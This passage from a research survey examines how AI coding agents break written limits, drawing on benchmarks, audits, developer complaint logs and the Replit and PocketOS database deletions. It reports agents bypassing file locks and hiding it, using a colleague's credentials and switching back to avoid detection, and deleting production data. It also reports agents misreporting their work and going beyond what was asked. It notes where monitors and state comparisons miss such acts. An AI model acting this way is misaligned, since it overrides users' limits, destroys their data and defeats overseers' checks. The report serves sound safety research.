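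Both studies find that the product matters more than the model inside it, though neither settles which product is safest. In SNARE, the choice of product accounted for 56 per cent of the explained variation between combinations of product and model, the choice of model for 21 per cent, and particular pairings for the rest. The same model may therefore keep to a written limit in one product and break it in another.

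SNARE also includes requests that explicitly deny permission. Of the 26 scenarios that caught at least 80 per cent of the combinations that ran them, seven contained such a denial. One of the seven, about skipping an unreliable test, caught all 19 combinations. These results may not show widespread defiance, because six of the other scenarios explicitly allowed the action and caught agents almost as reliably. The rule about new and missing files probably explains much of both results.

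### A rule about locked files

Agents sometimes recognise a test and behave better than usual. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tried to avoid this by starting from 100 real coding sessions. They cut each session partway through and had a second model continue it, playing both the user and the computer. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.

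In one scenario, the user asked for a feature that required changing a file, but the agent's edit failed with an error because the file was read-only. The agent could have reported this to the user, but in 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions, depending on the model, it tried to get round the lock. Nobody had told the agent why the file was locked, and the lock might have been an accident, so "disobedience" would be too harsh a word for this.

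Lim and Neo then repeated the test with a rule in CLAUDE.md, the file where users of Claude Code keep standing instructions. The rule forbade the agent to edit read-only files or change their permissions.

| Model | Sessions with a bypass after the rule was added |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 of 100 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 of 100 |
| Kimi K3 | 13 of 100 |

This is the best evidence that a written entry can work on a recent model. Like Weld and Etzioni's rule about tape, the rule covered a kind of file instead of listing individual files, and two of the three models applied it every time. But zero bypasses in 100 tasks is compatible with a true rate of 3 or 4 per cent, or 30 to 40 bypasses in 1,000 such tasks.

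Kimi K3's failures varied. In one session it acknowledged the rule but treated it as another obstacle, reasoning "I'm told not to modify it, I need to work around it", and tried several version-control tricks. In another, it unlocked the file by reflex, reread the rule, left the file alone and put the change in a different one. This counts as a violation, although the file's contents didn't change. It would be hard to explain either case by saying the model hadn't noticed the list.

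### What developers complain about

Laboratory scenarios don't show which limits people set in practice. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 logged sessions from 1,639 software projects. A language model extracted 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done, and human reviewers judged 93 per cent of a sample of these episodes to be genuine.

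The agent had broken an explicit constraint in 38 per cent of the episodes (about 6,200) and had gone beyond the request on its own initiative in 10 per cent. An episode can belong to both groups. People complained much more often about broken instructions than about unlisted changes, perhaps because it is easier to notice and object when an agent does something they have just forbidden.

These percentages are shares of complaints, so they don't show how often agents obey a constraint. Many of the constraints also weren't meant to protect anything. For example, developers had told agents to stop asking for confirmation or to reuse an existing to-do list.

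Some cases do concern things that should have stayed the same. Tang and colleagues attribute 4.3 per cent of episodes, about 690, to lost context, in which the agent failed to carry an earlier decision forward. In one example, an agent deleted an artefact the developer had asked it to preserve. They don't count such deletions separately. Zhong and colleagues' reports include instructions lost in a similar way.

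Serious damage was rare. Nine in ten episodes only wasted the developer's effort or reduced their trust, and just 11 caused damage that was hard to reverse. Most of those 11 involved an agent crossing an explicit limit. One agent finalised a release without the required confirmation, and another rewrote a project's history and deleted uncommitted work.

An agent's own account of whether it kept to the list is unreliable. In about 1,000 episodes, an agent both broke a constraint and misreported its work, typically by claiming to have met a condition when the conversation showed otherwise. Between February 2025 and April 2026, complaints became less frequent per message, but broken constraints and inaccurate reports made up a growing share of them. Agents seem to have improved faster at writing code than at following restrictions.

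### Two lost databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin of the software community SaaStr was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, a temporary ban on changes to the software. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reports that the agent also had an instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The agent deleted the live production database without showing the change first, erasing more than 1,200 records of executives and nearly as many of companies.

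Both instructions applied, and following either one would have prevented the deletion, so a missing entry was not the cause. The agent later wrote that it had "panicked", but a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause. It also told Lemkin that restoring the data would not work, but Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that he then recovered the data manually.

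Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced a "planning-only" mode and better ways to undo changes. The company also began separating its development and production databases. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes Masad as saying that the separation was meant to prevent such deletions "categorically". In effect, Replit replaced a written instruction to the agent with a limit that the system would enforce.

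The second loss happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"*, the agent found a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. The volume held the production data and the recent backups.

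The agent made the deletion with an access token it came across while working. PocketOS hadn't realised that the token allowed such deletions. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* adds that Railway's interface let a single call erase a volume and its backups without asking for confirmation. The first reports, such as Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*, described months of customers' data as lost, but The Verge says PocketOS eventually recovered it.

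PocketOS also had written limits. Crane recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent afterwards listed the specific safety rules it had violated, though The Verge advises caution about details that come from the chatbot itself. The written rules were only one of the protections that failed.

| Protection | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Replit: the code freeze and the order to show changes first | The agent ignored both |
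| PocketOS: safety rules in words | The agent broke them, by its own account |
| PocketOS: a barrier between test systems and live data | Missing, because the token worked on both |
| PocketOS: backups | Defeated by an unforeseen condition, since they were on the volume that the agent deleted |

The backup failure is a clear example of the qualification problem. The rule "Delete only what has a backup" would have permitted the deletion, because a backup existed until the agent deleted it. A rule about the result, such as "a copy of the live data must still exist afterwards", would have forbidden the deletion, but an agent could have predicted the violation only if it knew where the backups were.

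### Limits that the system enforces

An agent can break a rule that exists only as text it reads. If the operating system or the hosting provider enforces the rule, it holds whether or not the agent complies, but only for actions that pass through that system. The system also enforces the rule as somebody configured it, which may not be how they think they configured it. At PocketOS, the token was in effect a permission list that allowed far more than anyone at the company knew.

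A file lock that the agent can remove belongs in the same category as a written rule. In Lim and Neo's sessions, the agent usually had the same control over the file as the user, so it could change the permissions and continue. In one session, GPT-5.6 Terra's first attempt was refused. It investigated, found a second lock that marks a file as unchangeable, correctly recognised it as deliberate protection, and removed it. The session continued for another sixty messages without the agent mentioning this to the user.

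A lock that only another account could open would have stopped that. It wouldn't have stopped Kimi K3 in a different session, where the model rebuilt the locked file's functions in a new file and tried to redirect the rest of the program to the new file. The locked file stayed unchanged, but the program stopped depending on it. Whether that breaks the limit depends on whether the user wanted to protect the file or the program's behaviour.

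*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents need better tools, not better instructions. Its benchmark has about 7,400 small tasks from 115 software projects. The tasks include completing a function, moving a function to another file and deleting one named file. Automatic checks look for 11 kinds of misbehaviour, including deleted files and unrequested edits. When asked to write the body of a function, the open-source agent smolagents, running GPT-5, also altered existing code or descriptions in half of the tasks. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 did so in about 2 per cent.

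Do and colleagues say that better prompting wouldn't fix these failures because the agents know enough but misuse their tools. They built a kit of guidelines and special-purpose tools that reduced misbehaviour by 52 per cent for smolagents and 32 per cent for OpenHands. Since the kit includes written guidelines, these figures don't show how much the tools contributed. The claim about prompting also doesn't hold for every kind of limit, since one written rule stopped two of Lim and Neo's three models from bypassing locks. The claim is more convincing for slips the agent may not notice, such as altering a description while filling in a function.

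### Approving effects instead of commands

Another way to enforce limits is to require a person or a program to approve each of the agent's actions. People do this poorly when requests are constant. Anthropic reports that users approve 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. A program can approve actions instead, but it must be able to predict what each action will do.

The text of a command often doesn't reveal what the command will change. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean && make", which tells the computer to clear out old build files and build the program again. What "clean" deletes depends on a file in the project, so an approver that reads only the command can't tell whether it will delete only files that the next build will recreate, or the source code and its history.

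Their system, Caper, runs the command before deciding:

1. It takes a snapshot of the isolated environment in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there with the network disconnected, and records changes to files, attempted connections, output and reads of sensitive files.
3. It gives a second language model the user's request, the conversation, the command and a short report of what happened.
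4. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

Wu and colleagues built 102 test tasks in which a tool that looks harmless also deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking the command in the safe version is always a mistake.

| What the approving model receives | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
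|---|---|---|
| No approval step | 71.6% | Not applicable |
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicting the effects prevented slightly more harm than observing them, but the approver still blocked most of the harmless commands. Wu and colleagues explain that a prediction leaves the approver uncertain, so it blocks the command. This fits the earlier tests in which models struggled to work out indirect effects. Running the command on a copy avoids that difficulty because the effects can be observed.

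It also matters who judges the observation. Zhong and colleagues' system, YoloFS, shows the agent a summary of its file changes after each command and lets it undo them. On the same 102 tasks, 35 per cent still ended in harm. The agent never undid anything in 36 of the runs, and 33 of those ended in harm. Caper, by contrast, leaves the decision to a model that didn't propose the command.

On a separate benchmark of 682 development tasks with more varied dangers, Caper reduced the rate of harmful outcomes from 19.7 to 6.7 per cent. It typically takes about three seconds per decision and costs about two cents per task, only slightly more than the same approver without a report.

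Caper, however, enforces a model's judgement rather than a list. The approving model decides whether the observed changes fall within the user's request, and it can be wrong. If the user had written "the papers must survive", the approver would have a definite condition to compare with the report, and an ordinary program could check that condition without a language model.

Caper also covers only shell commands, and its trial run requires the network to be disconnected or simulated. The single call that destroyed PocketOS's data went to servers run by another company, Railway. Caper would have recorded an attempted connection and perhaps blocked it, but it couldn't have tested the deletion on a snapshot of Railway's servers. It would also miss a program that delays its damage until after the trial run.

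### Comparing the state before and after

Many of these tests detect side effects by comparing the system's state before and after a task. AppWorld, a 2024 benchmark in which agents use simulated everyday apps, checks the apps' databases this way. An agent fails if it doesn't make the changes the task requires or if it makes others, which AppWorld calls collateral damage. The test therefore contains a list of permitted changes that the agent never sees.

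For the tidying task, such a check would record the five files before and after the agent runs. Only the two junk files, scratch.tmp and .DS_Store, should be gone. If .env.old is gone too, the check reports it, even if nobody thought about credentials. Checking afterwards is much easier than predicting the loss, and unlike a formally verified modifies clause, it doesn't require anyone to analyse the agent's code. But it finds the damage only after it has happened, so on a real disk it needs a snapshot to restore from.

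The comparison can detect only changes in what it records. SNARE's check for unexpected changes looks at which files exist, so it misses cases where an agent overwrites a file and keeps its name, although separate rules check for some specific changes to contents. This gap is serious because overwriting was even more common than deletion in Zhong and colleagues' reports. *Overeager Coding Agents* compares a fingerprint of each file's contents, which detects any change to them.

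Neither comparison detects that an agent has read a file. In one of SNARE's tasks, an agent has to write a script that moves an old database to a new format. All four products opened a settings file and copied into the script the live database's connection string, which tells a program where to find the database. SNARE's file check can't distinguish this script from a careful one, because it would flag both. To catch such cases, both benchmarks also record the agent's commands and tool calls and search them for particular patterns, which somebody has to think of in advance.

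Some changes are also invisible because the agent reverses them. In another of Lim and Neo's scenarios, GitHub rejects the user's credentials, but the agent can access a colleague's. In one session, DeepSeek V4 Pro switched to the colleague's account, submitted the user's code under the colleague's name, and switched back. This left the settings on the user's computer as they had been at the start, so a comparison of local files would have missed the switch. The evidence was on GitHub. The switch itself would have counted as a change under Wang and colleagues' operational definition of "nothing else changes", but not under their observational one.

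Comparisons can also count too many changes. Running a program often creates temporary files, so Do and colleagues filter some of them out before counting. A simple comparison would also attribute a co-author's edits to the agent. Benchmarks avoid this problem because nobody else uses the test computer.

### Written non-goals

None of these studies tests a non-goal in the strict sense, which is a statement that the user isn't seeking some outcome. The closest evidence comes from *Overeager Coding Agents*, where an explicit out-of-scope statement reduced overstepping by only about three percentage points. In that benchmark, "out of scope" marks a boundary the agent mustn't cross, but software planners often use the phrase to mean "we aren't going to work on that", which is a non-goal.

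If agents often violate explicit limits, a statement that only describes the user's aims probably won't work any better. This is a guess, because an agent might take a non-goal as a hint, or the statement might draw its attention to something it would otherwise have ignored.

Lim and Neo's third scenario offers some indirect evidence. The user only asks questions, such as why something is slow or how feasible a feature would be, and never requests a change, so changing the code is not the goal, although nobody says so. Kimi K3 edited files anyway in 31 of 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. Some edits affected only comments or notes. In other cases the agent did the work outright, and in one session DeepSeek answered a question about feasibility by building the feature.

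In one of these sessions, Kimi K3 reasoned that the user had asked a question but that "it might be inviting a solution". The user had not said whether they wanted changes, and the agent resolved the ambiguity by doing more. The user could have stated a non-goal, such as "I'm not asking for any changes", or a prohibition, such as "don't change any files". Running the same 100 sessions with each sentence would show whether agents treat the two differently.
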